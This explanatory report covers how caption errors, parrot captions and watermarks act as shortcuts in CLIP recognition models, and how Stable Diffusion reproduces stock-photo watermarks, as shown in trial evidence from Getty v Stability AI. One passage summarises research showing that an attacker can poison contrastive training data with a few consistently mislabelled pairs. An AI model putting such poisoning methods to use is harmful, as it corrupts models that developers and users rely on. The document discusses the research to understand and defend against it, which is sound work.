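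Larger amounts of caption error do harm even if guidance can remove the random part, probably because the guidance formula assumes that the network has learned both distributions exactly. In practice, every mismatched pair uses up a training step and leaves the network with a rougher estimate of what belongs with the caption.

These experiments are limited as evidence about web captions in two ways. The "clean" CC-3M already had many mismatched captions, so the text models were trained on more errors than the stated percentages. More importantly, none of the set-ups repeatedly gave the same kind of picture the same wrong label. Slight corruption helped in a variant that confined the wrong labels to a subset of classes and in another where GPT-4 rewrote captions to make them partly wrong, but the wrong labels within the subset were still random.

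### Consistent errors and rare concepts

When a caption is rare, the same error repeated in only a few pairs can distort what the model learns about it, because $p(c)$ is in the denominator of the ratio. Suppose a phrase occurs in ten of 400 million pairs, and five of those ten have the same wrong kind of picture. Only one pair in 80 million is faulty, too few to noticeably change the overall error rate, but half of the model's examples of the phrase are wrong.

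Carlini and Terzis, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), studied attackers who deliberately add images with wrong captions to training data. They conclude that an attacker can succeed by adding only pairs that consistently link one picture to the wrong concept, without changing the rest of the dataset. They attribute this to how closely contrastive models fit their training examples. The same number of wrong captions scattered at random would have been outweighed by the correct ones.

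How much caption errors hurt a model's performance on a concept also depends on how many good examples of that concept it has seen. Udandarao and colleagues compared their concept counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its count, so each tenfold increase in examples produced a similar gain, whether from a hundred to a thousand or from a million to ten million.

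The pattern might have come from test pictures that happened to resemble common training pictures. To check, researchers removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a set of 200 million LAION pairs and examined a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was considerably lower, but the straight line remained. The line also appeared in models trained on 30 million entirely synthetic pairs, whose mix of concepts was quite unlike the web's.

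Accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of good pairs, which helps explain why random errors lower it so little on average. Losing 30% of a concept's good pairs is about 0.15 of a tenfold step. If a tenfold step adds 10 points of accuracy (an invented figure), the loss is about 1.5 points. In Pareek and colleagues' model, the mismatched pairs also interfere with learning, so the loss is closer to that from halving the data, or about 3 points.

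A few repeated caption errors can outweigh the correct examples of a rare concept. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the concepts they examined were almost absent from the training data relative to its size. They tested 40 CLIP models on 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although the drop was smaller for larger models. A bigger crawl won't necessarily balance the data, because a concept that is rare in one web collection is usually rare in others. Concept frequencies had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 across four datasets with very different sizes and cleaning methods.

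### Whether models can separate things that appear together

The ideal similarity suggests that CLIP will learn any regular association, even one unrelated to a word's meaning. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found evidence of this with ordinary objects. They used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more often two words appear in the same LAION-400M caption than chance predicts. This is the same log ratio as in the ideal similarity, but for two words instead of a picture and a caption. They then generated pictures for 200,000 word pairs, each combining an ImageNet object with something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the object.

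Accuracy closely tracked how familiar a picture's pairings were, with a correlation of 0.97. It was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of pictures with the most familiar pairings than on the 5% with the least familiar. This gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest model to 13.4 for the largest. The same object was harder to recognise in an unusual pairing, and pasting a small picture of an unlikely object into real ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. Most of these associations reflected things that really go together, but training cannot distinguish them from associations created by a shop's habit of adding its name to captions.

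Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reach the more hopeful conclusion that CLIP can learn objects separately even though some of them often appear together. From two standard sets of captioned photographs, they selected those whose combination of objects never occurred in a model's training data, although each object did. CLIP models found the right photograph for a caption about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. The frequency of the individual objects in the training data predicted how often the models succeeded.

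The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests differed. Wiedemer and colleagues searched with captions that named the objects, and counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the first ten. Qu and Xie required the model to pick the one right name out of 1,000 classes, with another object present as a distraction. A model can know both objects well enough to find a photograph but, when it has to name one of them, still be biased by which objects usually appear together.

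A repeated caption error probably does the most damage when the training data has few or no counterexamples. If a shop's name appears in captions for hundreds of different products, the model has many chances to learn that the name doesn't mean, for example, "sunglasses". But if a mark in the images almost always comes with the same caption phrase, the model has hardly any chance to learn that the two are separate.

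## Printed text and watermarks as shortcuts in recognition models

If a mark nearly always appears with the same word, a recognition model can predict the word without recognising the thing it names. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that accompanies a label in the training data but has no connection to the label's meaning. The classic cases come from datasets where every picture has a class label. Web captions create a stronger version of the problem because many repeat words printed in the picture.

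### Horses with a source tag

PASCAL VOC is a collection of photographs that researchers long used to compare recognition methods. Its makers gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, and the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). About a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag in the lower left corner.

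In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin et al. (2019) compared two classifiers trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, which has 9,963 pictures. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that condenses small patches of a picture into one list of numbers. The other was a neural network already trained on other pictures. Both recognized horses well.

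To find out which pixels each classifier used, the team applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the classifier's output score and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the total. The largest shares fell on the horse and rider in the neural network, but on the tag in the Fisher vector classifier. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when the researchers added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's decision. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this reliance on the tag a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was taking cues from its master.

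A tag can work as a shortcut even though only 20% of horse pictures have it, as long as it is rare elsewhere. If 5% of all pictures show a horse and the tag appears on 0.1% of the rest (both figures are assumed for illustration), then 91% of the tagged pictures show a horse. The tag is also easier to learn than the horse, because it looks much the same every time, while horses vary in colour, pose and distance. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because the test photographs come from the same source and have the same tags.

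The neural network's earlier training probably protected it, since it could already recognise horses. But Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its pixel maps by similarity and found that it identified some aeroplanes by the padding at the edge of the picture, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Neural networks can also learn to rely on the watermarks in horse pictures. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained one to separate PASCAL's horses from ImageNet's pictures, and its highest scores fell on the watermarks and on the bars and fences that horses jump over.

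### Cartons with Chinese watermarks

ImageNet has a similar fault in its "carton" class. Many training pictures have Chinese text across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of pictures overall.

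They then added a transparent watermark, a repeated Chinese word meaning "shortcut", to the centre of every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The models responded to the watermark even though its wording didn't appear in the training pictures, so the presence of a watermark seems to matter more than its wording.

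ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 points, far less than its accuracy fell, so mistaking images for cartons explains only part of the drop. Some of the rest is probably due to the text covering the middle of the picture, and some to other classes that also respond to Chinese text.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) searched 20 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to vision transformers, for classes whose output scores respond to added text. They made four marked copies of each of 998 ImageNet pictures, adding a random string of seven Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits at a random spot. For each class in each network, they measured how well the output score separated marked pictures from clean ones. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a random marked picture gets a higher score than a random clean one. An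 AUC of 0.5 means that the mark makes no difference.

Chinese marks had by far the largest effect. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have nothing to do with writing. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese marks. Some classes' scores reliably dropped when a mark appeared. For the other three scripts, the most sensitive classes were ones such as "web site" and "book jacket", whose pictures do contain text. The study measured scores rather than final answers, so a class can be sensitive to the mark without becoming the network's top choice.

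The sensitivity can also pass to other models, because developers often keep a trained network fixed and train only a new last layer for their own task. Bykov and colleagues did this with the network DenseNet-161 and a different set of pictures, leaving out the internal features that reacted most strongly to Chinese watermarks. Dropping 0.5% of the features greatly reduced the new model's sensitivity, and dropping up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to search for such features without any pictures, by checking which ones behave unlike the rest of their layer.

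CLIP models have a weaker form of the carton shortcut. Li and colleagues tested three without any training on ImageNet's labels, and the models were 3.6 to 4.9 points less accurate on watermarked pictures than on clean ones. Accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points in two of the models and by 16 in the third, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so these are gains of six and eight pictures. A finer measure is the average probability of "carton" on the carton pictures, which rose with the watermark by 1.75 points in OpenAI's model and by 13.76 in a model of the same design trained on LAION-400M. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with such watermarks in LAION's data, which could explain how the LAION models learned the association.

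Training a model to avoid one shortcut can make it rely more on another. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in other styles, to make it rely less on surface texture, gained 52 points on cartons when the watermark appeared, compared with 40 for the ordinary version. Developers who know about a watermark can overlay it on random training pictures so that it no longer predicts the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that training data alone is not enough to identify which features are shortcuts, because two different accounts of what causes the labels can fit the same data equally well. In practice, developers edit pictures or phrases to break the links they suspect, and these edits cover only some of the shortcuts in real data.

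### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Unlike the horse tag, which appeared with horses only by coincidence, the title printed on a book cover predicts the caption when the caption is the title, and CLIP's training task rewards a model for using it.

Suppose that 1% of the pairs in a batch of 32,768 show a book captioned with its title. A model that recognises books but can't read narrows each cover down to about 328 captions, so its loss in choosing among them is ln 328, or about 5.8. A model that reads the title can pick the right caption and bring this loss close to zero without learning anything about what the cover illustration shows.

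In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) counted captions that repeat text printed in their pictures, using 1.99 billion image-caption pairs from LAION-2B. They used a program to find and transcribe the printed text, and counted a caption as a parrot caption if it shared at least one word with that text. The program found text in 54.6% of the pictures, and about 61% of those had a parrot caption. That is 664 million pairs, or a third of the whole set. SlidePlayer's slides are an obvious source, and the team also found posters, book covers, advertisements and television screenshots.

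The count is approximate because the published rule counts any shared word, even "of", but misses words that the program misspelled. In total, 15% of caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% allowing for small spelling differences. The paper's introduction says that over 90% of captions share a word with the picture, which disagrees with its own count of exact matches.

In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) checked 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand and found a similar figure, with text in the picture matching the caption in 39.8% of them.

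| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The scene or object; no text in the picture | 46.7% |
| The scene or object; the picture also has unrelated text | 9.8% |
| Both the scene or object and the printed text | 19.1% |
| Only the printed text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

The last row roughly agrees with the 5% to 7% rate of irrelevant captions that Udandarao and colleagues found in LAION-400M. Pairs linked only by printed text are several times as common, and a check for irrelevant captions wouldn't flag them because the caption does match something in the picture.

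### Why CLIP filtering favours parrot captions

Lin and colleagues tested how much printed text contributes to the CLIP scores that LAION used to filter its pairs. They painted over the text in each picture, filling the gap from the surrounding pixels, and scored the picture again with the same caption. Painting over any part of a picture might lower its score, so for comparison they painted over areas shaped like the text in other pictures.

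| Picture | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No printed text | 0.322 |
| Printed text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All printed text painted over | 0.297 |
| Only the words shared with the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Other areas painted over, matching all the text in another picture | 0.326 |
| Other areas painted over, matching the shared words in another picture | 0.334 |

Removing all the text lowered the score by 0.038, while painting over comparable areas elsewhere lowered it by only 0.010. The text therefore accounted for nearly 0.03 of the score. That is a large difference for LAION's filter because many pairs score just above its cut-off of 0.28. A picture only loosely related to its caption can pass if words matching the caption are printed on it. Text unrelated to the caption can instead lower the score. Lin and colleagues found pictures whose scores rose after they removed the text,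 such as one of a bag with "EMILY" on it.

CLIP's unpublished training data probably also included many parrot captions, which repeat text printed in the image, and the training task would have rewarded reading that text. Filtering a new dataset with CLIP then favors the same kind of pairs. In CC-12M, which was built without CLIP, 6% of caption words appear in the image, compared with 15% in LAION-2B, which was filtered with CLIP. This difference is consistent with CLIP filtering raising the share of parrot captions, though CC-12M's makers also cleaned its captions by other rules.

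The preference for printed text may grow from one model to the next. Lin and colleagues drew single words on blank backgrounds and used each model to score how well the picture matched the word. The average score was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for an open model trained on LAION-2B. CLIP scores from different models are not strictly comparable, so this gap alone is weak evidence.

### Training with and without parrot captions

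Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on selections from LAION-2B and tested them on ImageNet. These are the results for ResNet-50.

| Training pictures | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 20.4% | 36.0% |
| Without printed text | 22.8% | 40.9% |
| With printed text only | 7.1% | 12.9% |

The text in the pictures did little harm by itself. In another set of runs, the team trained only on pictures with printed text, again using three million pairs per run. When none of the caption's words appeared in the picture, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the result for randomly selected pairs. Accuracy fell to 3.1% when at least 30% of the caption's words appeared in the picture, and to 1.2% when all of them did.

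The team then grouped pairs by how much their CLIP score changed when the text was removed. Pairs whose score rose had an average original score of 0.319, and a model trained on them reached 18.1%. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average original score of 0.376, and a model trained on them reached 0.9%. In these two groups, the higher average CLIP score went with much worse training data.

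Learning to read is probably only part of the explanation. Posters, slides and book covers show few of the animals and objects in ImageNet, so a model trained mostly on them would do badly even if it never learned to read. Maini and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of text by making their own image-caption pairs. They started from 180,000 ImageNet pictures with web captions, added pairs of one kind at a time, and measured how much accuracy on a ten-class test rose or fell per million added pairs.

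Pairs whose pictures matched their captions helped by about the same amount whether the picture had no text (+0.23), random text (+0.24) or the caption itself printed on it (+0.27). Mismatched pairs did harm (−0.80), and printing the caption on an unrelated picture did not make up for the mismatch (−0.89). The experiment shows that developers can keep pictures with text as long as the rest of the picture fits the caption. It does not show that reading text is harmful in itself, because the pairs in which only the printed text matched the caption also linked that caption to a picture of something else. Unrelated text was harmless here partly because it was random. A mark that kept appearing with one class, like the text on the cartons, could still become a shortcut.

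### Hiding the text before scoring

T-MARS, a filter by Maini and colleagues, finds the areas of a picture that contain text and fills each one with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. It then uses CLIP to score the altered picture against the original caption, and discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. Training uses the original pictures from the remaining pairs, text included. The filter only has to locate text, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to read it.

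If a book cover shows only a title, removing the title leaves nothing that matches the caption, so the image's similarity score falls. If the word "vintage" is removed from the label in a photo captioned "vintage wine", the photo still shows a wine bottle, so it remains related to its caption.

The team tested the filter by training models on samples of LAION-400M and on part of CommonPool, using the same amount of training with and without filtering. The table gives the models' ImageNet accuracy.

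| Filter | 64 million LAION pairs | 128 million CommonPool pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 17.6% |
| CLIP score | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| Drop pictures whose text matches the caption | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The LAION models were ResNet-50s. Filtering LAION again by CLIP score, with the text left in the images, gave slightly worse results than no further filtering, probably because LAION had already removed most mismatched pairs and a higher cut-off favours parrot captions. CommonPool had not been through a CLIP filter, so it had many more pairs to remove. Combining T-MARS with a second filter that looks for mislabelled pairs raised the CommonPool figure to 33.8%, 6.5 points above CLIP filtering. In the LAION tests, which ranged from 2 million to 64 million pairs, the advantage of T-MARS over no filtering grew with the size of the pool.

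T-MARS also discards good pairs. Of the 500 pairs that the team sorted by hand, it removed 95 of the 103 whose caption matched only the text printed in the picture, but it removed 76 of the 234 whose picture matched the caption and contained no text. It kept 46 of the 96 pairs where both the text and the picture matched the caption, while the rule that drops every picture whose text matches its caption kept only 21.

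### Logos, X-rays and newer encoders

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in CLIP's image encoder. They extended relevance propagation to pairs of images to show which parts make their vectors similar. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came largely from a logo with text in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone, relied on the truck itself.

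The researchers trained simple classifiers on each encoder's vectors to tell eight kinds of truck apart, and tested them with a logo added to every picture. The logo lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP and from 74.8% to 74.5% with SimCLR, while accuracy with Barlow Twins stayed at 80.2%. When the researchers removed the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it.

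Kauffmann and colleagues used vectors from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined scans without COVID-19 from a large American archive with scans from a smaller collection that had both infected and uninfected patients. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall and got every archive scan right, but this concealed a high error rate in the smaller collection, where it wrongly labelled 40% of the uninfected patients as infected. The 40% is a rough figure, since the test set had only 25 uninfected patients from that collection. Text-like annotations on the scans accounted for much of the similarity between infected patients' X-rays. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, warns that such faults can spread to every specialised model built on a flawed encoder.

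Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects less to the data than to the way a model learns. The contrast between CLIP and the two encoders that learn without captions supports this view, because only a model that has to match pictures with text gains much from reading the words in a picture. The data also matter. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text. Its average score on the pictures of single words was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's model. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, against 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which had trained on nearly four times as many pairs.

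Researchers have also tried to remove shortcuts from newer encoders after training. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, worked with CLIP, Google's SigLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions. Their tests cover unwanted features of several kinds, including watermarks. For each feature, they look for a direction $v$ in the space of the encoder's vectors. One simple method averages the vectors of 500 pictures with the feature and of 500 without it, and takes the difference. They scale $v$ to length 1 and remove that part of a picture's vector $h$:

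$$\bar{h} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Ideally, a classifier would then treat a marked picture like its clean copy, and its answers for clean pictures would stay the same. In controlled tests, only some methods of choosing $v$ removed the effect completely. A linear support vector machine was among the best methods at separating pictures with and without the feature, but it still changed results for pictures that never had it.

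### When a model needs to read

A model that answers questions about receipts, charts or street signs has to connect printed words with their meaning, and parrot captions, which repeat the text visible in an image, are an easy way to teach that. Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP, a model that captions images and answers questions about them. They trained it on different sets of three million image-caption pairs from LAION, then trained it further for each task.

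| Training pairs | Questions about scenes | Questions about printed text | Captions for ordinary photographs | Captions for pictures with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.1% | 15.4% | 115.6 | 53.7 |
| Pictures without text | 71.2% | 13.7% | 116.2 | 41.5 |
| Pictures with text only | 68.9% | 19.1% | 108.9 | 92.1 |
| CLIP score falls by at least 0.3 without the text | 64.2% | 18.4% | 95.3 | 91.1 |

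The caption columns use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones people wrote (higher is better). Training only on pictures with text raised the scores for reading and lowered those for ordinary scenes. The most extreme selection, in the last row, gave worse results than this on all four tasks, so even a model meant for documents gains nothing from training only on parrot captions.

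A developer building a model to recognise animals or products can safely drop image-caption pairs linked only by printed text, but one building a document reader should keep a good share of them. Developers who need both can keep the pairs and correct for the shortcut later, using the original encoder for tasks that need reading. Kauffmann and colleagues corrected for it by removing CLIP's text-sensitive features for a truck classifier, but they tested this on only one early CLIP model and eight kinds of truck. The method would also only help with shortcuts that someone has already noticed.

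## Stock-photo watermarks in generated images

A recognition model can rely on a watermark without showing it, but an image generator that has learned the same mark may draw it. Stable Diffusion, which university researchers in Germany developed with support from the British company Stability AI, was released publicly on 22 August 2022. Five days later, a user posted pictures from it with the name of iStock, a stock-photo website, across them. Getty Images, the agency that owns iStock, sued Stability in January 2023. The trial produced unusually detailed evidence on generated watermarks because both sides ran tests and the court saw Stability's internal messages. Most of that evidence is in the High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025).

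Getty puts a grey see-through banner on every picture it displays online, with the company's name and, on photographs, the photographer's name beneath. Customers who pay for a licence get a copy without the banner. Each picture's alt text contains its caption, and Getty's captions for news pictures are often long and exact. One names Barack Obama and François Hollande, the White House lawn where they reviewed troops, and the date. A program that collects image-text pairs therefore picks up a watermarked picture with a much better caption than most, and the pair should pass CLIP filtering easily. The caption doesn't mention the banner, but a diffusion model trained on the pair is still trained to reproduce it.

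### One mark on many pictures

The two technical experts, Professor Farid for Getty and Professor Brox for Stability, agreed on most of the explanation. Stable Diffusion generates what looks like Getty's watermark because some of its training images had that watermark. To reproduce it on new images, the model probably had to be trained on varied images that had the watermark but different captions. If the watermark had appeared on only one image, repeated many times, the model would have memorized the whole image, not just the watermark.

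Diffusion models reproduce stock-photo watermarks because of how they are trained. An error in the noise estimate counts equally anywhere in the picture, including under the watermark banner. The faces, stadiums and buildings vary across Getty's photographs while the banner stays nearly the same, so a good estimate of the banner lowers the error on all of them. The network also receives the captions, which don't mention the banner, so training can only link it to words the captions do contain, such as the names of sports clubs and politicians.

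The experts agreed that the likelihood of a watermark depends at least on how often it occurs in the training data and on the user's prompt. Some prompts produce it often and others hardly ever do. Guidance increases this difference, as with the logo in the earlier calculation.

Nobody knows how many watermarked pictures must be in the training data for a model to reproduce the watermark. The experts pointed to research by Carlini and colleagues, who found that diffusion models memorized whole pictures that occurred between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data, but they could not say whether the same range holds for a watermark. They were also unsure whether it is easier or harder to get a model to produce a watermark than a memorized picture. A tester can use a memorized picture's caption as the prompt, but a watermark appears on pictures with many different captions, so it is less obvious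 which prompt to use.

Generated watermarks range from a legible "iStock" to a grey smudge. Some variation is inevitable because each image starts from different random noise. The training data probably adds to it, since the photographer's name under Getty's logo changes from photo to photo.

Stability's support staff gave a customer a similar explanation in February 2023. They wrote that certain words in a prompt make a watermark likely because many training pictures captioned with those words had one.

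Some users tried to remove the marks with a negative prompt, which lists things the picture should not contain. The negative prompt usually replaces the blank caption in the guidance formula, so that sampling moves away from pictures that match it. One Reddit user reported that "watermark" or "text" as a negative prompt usually worked. Another still got a lot of watermarks, and a third excluded "text" and got a ghostly stamp anyway. The training captions could explain these mixed results. Using "watermark" as a negative prompt works only if the model has learned to associate the word with the marks, and captions like Getty's describe the event in the photograph without mentioning the watermark.

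### Phrases that bring out the marks

Well before the lawyers tested anything, users had noticed that certain phrases produced watermarks. The pictures posted in August 2022 came from a prompt for a factory that began with "vector art", a kind of digital drawing built from lines and shapes. Of the four pictures, one clearly had iStock's mark and another seemed to. In September, a message on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, warned that prompts containing "vector art" very frequently produced a repeated iStock mark. Hugging Face forwarded the message to Stability's chief executive. In October, another user told Getty about a prompt that produced an iStock mark on well over half of the pictures.

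For the trial, Farid and Getty's solicitors tested seven versions of Stable Diffusion. Versions 1.2 to 1.4 date from August 2022, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 from the end of that year. SDXL, a larger model, followed in mid-2023. Despite its number, version 1.6 came last. Stability released it in November 2023 and based it on SDXL's design.

The team used captions copied from Getty's websites, ChatGPT rewordings of those captions, and prompts written by Ms Varty, a witness for Getty. She put "news photo" and "vector art" into some of her prompts because she thought these phrases might produce watermarks. Others imitated Getty's style for news captions, which gives a person, an event, a date and a place. One of these described an invented player from an invented club, "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur", celebrating a win over Arsenal.

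The table counts the watermarked pictures that Getty presented from these tests. The last column is the total for Varty's prompts minus the "news photo" and "vector art" pictures.

| Version | Getty's captions | Reworded captions | "news photo" | "vector art" | Prompts in Getty's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
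| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SDXL and 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the "vector art" pictures had iStock's watermark, and all the others had Getty's. This matches what the sites offer, since iStock sells illustrations and other ready-made creative material, including vector files, while Getty's own sites have many news photographs. The model therefore reproduces the watermark that accompanied those words in the training data.

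The model does not need an exact caption to produce the watermark. Brox thought ChatGPT's rewording would make no real difference, because the concepts in a prompt matter more than its wording. The last column also suggests that a prompt merely written like a Getty caption can produce the mark. But the counts can't show which kind of prompt is most likely to produce it, because they leave out how many unmarked pictures each kind produced.

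Some marks appeared without any such phrase. With version 2.1, one user typed "photo of two girls hugging" and got a Getty mark. Another asked for a "japanese temple garden with blooming sakura and kami" and said half the pictures had something like Getty's grey stamp. Brox accepted that neither prompt had the features he expected to make a watermark more likely. The marks possibly appeared because many stock photographs show hugging friends and Japanese gardens, but nobody presented a count of the training captions that could confirm this.

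SDXL and version 1.6 produced no watermarks in about 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to bring them out. They did produce some in separate tests that Getty had run for a copyright claim it later dropped. SDXL drew a distorted Getty mark on a picture of the actor Donald Glover, and version 1.6 drew marks on three pictures of the Gabba, a sports ground in Brisbane. The prompts for two of the four pictures were Getty captions, and a third was a reworded Getty caption. The fourth ended with "Getty Images stock photo", so it was effectively a request for the mark.

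### Why neither side measured a rate

Getty's tests were meant to find out whether the models could produce watermarks at all. Varty told the court that this was her only interest, and that she kept using any prompt that produced them, even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. Brox called the tests an "adversarial attack", researchers' term for a deliberate attempt to make a model produce a particular output. He did not mean this as a criticism, and he accepted the tests as proof that such prompts exist. Both experts agreed that testing with prompts chosen this way probably overestimates how common the marks are.

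Stability instead drew 1,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 2 million pictures, with their prompts, that people made with the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. It used them for 4,000 requests each to versions 1.4, 2.1, SDXL and 1.6, and none of the pictures had a watermark. Stability also tried 525 Getty captions that customers had typed into Getty's own image generator. The roughly 2,100 pictures from each of the four versions had no watermarks either, except perhaps for two badly distorted ones in the corner of a single picture.

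A model version with no watermarks in its sample may still produce them at a low rate. If the 4,000 pictures from one version were independent, a true rate above about 0.075% would give no watermarks less than 5% of the time. But the pictures came from only 1,000 prompts, and the prompt strongly influences whether a watermark appears. If each prompt counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 0.3%. A sample of this size can also miss a phrase associated with watermarks. If, hypothetically, one prompt in 1,000 contained "vector art", a random sample of 1,000 prompts would have a 37% chance of including no prompt with that phrase.

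By October 2022, people had created 170 million pictures on DreamStudio, Stability's own web service. If one in 1,000 had a watermark, that would be 170,000 pictures, so the absence of watermarks in Stability's sample is compatible with the many complaints online.

Brox said a million samples would have been better than a few thousand. He also thought Stability had probably underestimated how common the watermarks were, because its prompts came from DiffusionDB, which may lean towards artists. Farid also thought the collection might lean that way. Artists who ask for paintings would rarely use the words that accompany news photographs.

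How often watermarks appear also depends on whether people type Getty-style captions into Stable Diffusion. Stability examined 10,000 real prompts from three days in 2025 and found only one that matched a Getty caption of five words or more. It was "a flower in the middle of the desert", a phrase anyone could have written without seeing the caption. Among users of Getty's own generator, about 15 prompts in 10,000 matched. This is probably an underestimate, because the prompts were in many languages and Getty counted only English matches. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, concluded that the two groups of users behave differently and set aside the results from prompts that copied, reworded or imitated captions.

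She did accept that people type "vector art" and "news photo". Users had demonstrably typed "vector art", and a prompt ending in "news photo" produced a widely shared picture of Donald Trump in jail, made with version 1.5. Farid added that users of another generator, Midjourney, often repeat stock phrases such as "85mm lens" because they like the resulting look. Someone who wants a realistic picture could easily use "news photo" in the same way.

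Getty only had to prove that each version of the model had, more likely than not, produced at least one watermarked image for a user in the UK. Stability never formally argued that the number of such images was too small to matter.

The watermark rate could have been estimated from the more than 243 million pictures by DreamStudio users that Stability held. If the rate were 0.1%, a random sample of 100,000 pictures, searched by a program and then checked by eye, would have been enough to measure it to within about 0.02 percentage points. Stability's solicitors said that the whole collection would take 472 hours to transfer and be extremely expensive to store, and Getty decided not to ask for it. The High Court of Justice held that Getty could not then complain about the missing evidence.

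The closest estimate of the natural rate comes from a prompt engineer at Stability, who wrote in July 2022, a few weeks before the first release, that a Getty-like mark showed up in architectural pictures "maybe once every 20-25 instances", or 4% to 5% of the time. This is one person's impression of one kind of picture, but it is far above the limit that Stability's random prompts suggest for pictures of all kinds. Both figures can be right if the rate varies greatly with the subject.

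### How much of the training data had marks

For the purposes of Getty's case against it, Stability admitted that LAION-2B-en has about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites, which is 0.53% of the dataset, or roughly one pair in 190. Getty's pictures cluster around certain subjects and phrases, so their share can be far higher for news events and close to zero for, say, anime characters. If they were spread evenly over all captions, a model trained on the whole dataset would draw Getty's watermark on about one picture in 190, whatever the prompt.

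The 12.3 million is not the number of Getty pictures that any version learned from. Stability trained the versions on different subsets of LAION-5B and filtered some of them, and some links may have stopped working. The judge declined to estimate the number and noted that there was no evidence on how the number of watermarked training pictures relates to the number of watermarked outputs.

An internal message at Stability suggests that watermarks of all kinds were much more common than Getty's alone. In February 2023 a researcher there reported that a model in training still drew clearly visible watermarks, and said this was to be expected because "it's in half of the data". The judge inferred that about half of the pictures in the dataset for the next version had a watermark. That is roughly a hundred times Getty's share of LAION-2B-en, but other agencies, shops and photographers also mark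 their pictures, and the datasets were probably different. The estimate rests on a passing remark in a chat, which included no definition of a watermark or method for counting them.

In March, a colleague wrote that an early build of SDXL was "making a watermark every other generation". Diffusion theory predicts this rate if the build was trained on the same data, in which half the images had watermarks. Guidance would change the rate little, because a watermark on half of all images is hardly more common with one prompt than with another. However, the messages don't establish that the data was the same.

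### Filtering by a watermark score

Stable Diffusion's developers first tried to prevent watermarks by using LAION's watermark scores to exclude watermarked images from the training data. There is no sign that they did this for version 1.1. For version 1.2, they continued training on image-caption pairs with an estimated watermark probability below 0.5, and the experts thought it likely that later versions used a filter too. Getty's tests still produced watermarks with versions 1.2 to 2.1.

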